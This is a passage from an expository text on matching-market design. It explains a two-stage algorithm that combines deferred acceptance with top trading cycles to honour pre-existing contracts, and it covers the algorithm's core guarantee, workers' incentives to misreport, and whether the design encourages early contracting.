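Doe's algorithm finds a match in the agreeable core in two stages. The first, *Propose*, is deferred acceptance with two changes. A worker with a contract may start proposing only once their firm holds a proposal from someone it prefers to them, or if it would rather have nobody. And if a worker proposes to the firm they have a contract with, the firm must take them back and refuse everyone else from then on. The first change protects firms that have contracts, and the second protects workers who have them. In the example,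 the stage runs as follows.

1. Worker 3 proposes to A, which prefers worker 3 to worker 1. Worker 1 may now propose.
2. Worker 1 proposes to B, which prefers worker 1 to worker 2. Worker 2 may now propose.
3. Worker 2 proposes to A, which prefers worker 3 and refuses.
4. Worker 2 proposes to B, which must take worker 2 back and so rejects worker 1.
5. Worker 1 proposes to A, which must take worker 1 back and so rejects worker 3.
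6. Worker 3 proposes to B, which refuses, and then to C, which accepts.

Worker 4 never proposes, because D receives no proposals. The stage leaves all three contracts in place and gives worker 3 a job at C.

The second stage, *Exchange*, uses *top trading cycles*, a method that Shapley and Herbert Scarf published in 1974 and credited to Gale. Suppose several people each own a house. Each person points to the owner of the house they like best, possibly themselves. Following the pointing from person to person eventually leads back to someone already passed, so there is always at least one ring. The people in a ring take the houses they point to and leave, and the others point again, choosing from the remaining houses. For example, if owners 1 and 3 both want house 2, and owner 2 wants house 3, then owners 2 and 3 swap and leave, and owner 1 keeps house 1.

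In Doe's version, the contracts take the place of the houses, and only pairs whose contracts survived the first stage take part. Each worker points to their favourite firm, choosing from their own firm and any firm that prefers them to its contracted worker. Worker 1 points to B and worker 2 to A, so they swap. Worker 4 would like A or B, but neither wants worker 4, so worker 4 stays at D.

The market needs both stages because top trading cycles alone would give firms too little choice among the workers who want them, and deferred acceptance alone could break contracts. The algorithm is ordinary deferred acceptance when nobody has a contract and a form of top trading cycles when everybody has one.

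Doe proves that the result is always in the agreeable core by showing that any agreeable coalition that can improve on a match contains a line or a ring. Each starts with a worker and firm who would rather have each other, then goes from the firm to the worker it has under contract, to that worker's firm in the coalition's plan, and so on. A line ends, in each direction, with somebody who has no contract or whom the plan leaves unmatched. The members of a ring only trade contract partners.

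The Propose stage removes every line, because each worker along it gets a chance to propose. The Exchange stage removes the rings. If a worker and a firm in this stage would rather have each other, the firm must have left in an earlier round than the worker. Each firm leaves in the same round as the worker it had under contract. Around a ring, the rounds would therefore get earlier at least once, never get later, and still return to the starting round, which is impossible. The exchange makes nobody worse off, so it creates no new lines.

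Unlike the set of stable matches, the agreeable core may not contain a match that is best for all the workers. Suppose three pairs have contracts, and the second and third pairs each want to trade partners with the first. If the worker in the first pair prefers one trade and the firm prefers the other, both resulting matches are in the agreeable core, and the workers disagree about which is better.

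### False lists and invented contracts

Under ordinary deferred acceptance, workers who propose cannot gain by lying. Doe proves that under every mechanism that always picks from the agreeable core, a worker can sometimes gain by lying.

Worker 1 in the example would gain by lying if their true ranking of the firms were B, C, A, D. If they report it truthfully, the first four steps run as before, but after B rejects worker 1, they propose to C, which accepts. Firm A keeps worker 3, and worker 1 gets their second choice. If worker 1 instead claims to prefer A to C, the algorithm runs as it did above, and the trade gives them their first choice, B. By lying, worker 1 keeps the contract with A and can trade it. Lying is risky, because if A did not want worker 2, there would be no trade, and worker 1 would be left with A, their third choice.

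Only workers who take part in both stages can gain from a false list. To gain, a worker must have a contract, and their firm must have received a better proposal, which the worker's own list cannot cause. The organisers can therefore calculate the maximum number of workers who could gain by lying.

A worker and a firm without contracts could also pretend to have one. Doe proves that both can gain only if the invented contract survives the first stage and they trade it in the second. The worker risks more, because if the trade fails, the worker has to take a job they may not want.

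Most employers have several places. Doe suggests treating each place as a separate firm, as deferred acceptance does, and attaching each contract to one place. If the employer instead counts as a single agent, any agreeable coalition that includes it must also include everyone it has signed, and the coalitions soon contain almost the whole market.

### Making the commitment inside the clearing house

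In Doe's scheme, people sign before the clearing house opens. Yenmez (2018), in *A college admissions clearinghouse*, proposes a clearing house where students can commit to enrol as part of the match and include financial aid in their preferences. A student could rank a committed place at one college with generous aid above an uncommitted place at another, but rank the first college lower without the aid. This would address the complaint that early decision makes students commit before they know the price.

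The clearing house can match a student with several colleges at once, so students who do not want to commit can still choose among offers later, as they do now. A committed student fills one place in a college's class, but an uncommitted student fills only a fraction of a place on average, so Yenmez lets contracts have different weights.

College choices of this kind can violate *path independence*, a condition that proofs of stability usually rely on. It requires a college to choose the same students from a pool whether it considers them all together or in batches. Yenmez proves that student-proposing deferred acceptance still produces a stable match if a modified version of each college's choice rule is path independent.

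Yenmez argues that this design would keep the benefits of commitment and remove the unfairness and the race to admit early. Doe's algorithm can work with contracts signed at any time, but it does nothing to delay signing. Yenmez's design requires the colleges to stop admitting students separately, and they have a reason to refuse if early decision protects them from competition, as the lawsuit alleges.

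### Whether the guarantee encourages early contracts

Doe suggests that his algorithm could bring people who sign outside the Match back into it. Taking part can only help those who already have contracts. If the contract holders in the four-firm market stayed away, the clearing house would have only worker 3 and firm C to match. When they take part, workers 1 and 2 and firms A and B all get better partners, and nobody is worse off.

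But the same guarantee makes early contracts more valuable. In the section on uncertain preferences, a worker and a firm gained by signing before they knew their own preferences. Each had a 20% chance of later preferring someone else who would take them, so in 4% of cases both would want to leave. In those cases, an ordinary binding contract would keep them together unless they renegotiated it, whereas Doe's algorithm would release them. The table shows the firm's chances under each arrangement.

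| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 74% | 10% | 16% |
| Binding contract outside the clearing house | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Binding contract that the clearing house honours | 82% | 10% | 8% |
| Contract that only the worker can leave | 66% | 10% | 24% |

The worker's chances are the same as the firm's in the first three rows, so honouring the contract raises both sides' gain from signing from 6 to 8 percentage points.

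Other early contracts from previous sections also remain worth signing. In Roth and Xing's example, the second-best firm signs the leading student, and Doe's algorithm would never end that contract, because the firm refuses to release the student if they turn out to be the best, and otherwise the best firm does not want them. Hospital A would still gain by signing applicant 4 before the match.

The algorithm can even create a new reason to sign. If worker 2 and B had not signed in the four-firm market, but the other two contracts had stayed in place, the algorithm would have produced the match in the ordinary core, and worker 2 would have gone to C. By signing with B, worker 2 gets their first choice instead of their third. B gets worker 1 either way, so it has no reason to refuse. Worker 3 falls from first choice to third as a result.

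Doe expects early offers to continue much as before and leaves open how people come to sign them. These examples suggest that a clearing house that fully honours contracts would attract people who had already signed, but also lead more people to sign. That may be acceptable in college admissions, where early commitments are already routine. In the Match, where the All In rule has removed most outside contracts, such a clearing house would probably bring many of them back.

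The algorithm can also honour a contract that binds only one side. Doe's example is a tenured professor, who may leave the university but whom the university cannot dismiss. The clearing house moves the professor to the bottom of the university's list, so the university never keeps a professor who wants to leave, but the professor can still insist on staying. If the firm's contract worked this way, the firm would have the chances shown in the last row of the table and would do better not to sign.
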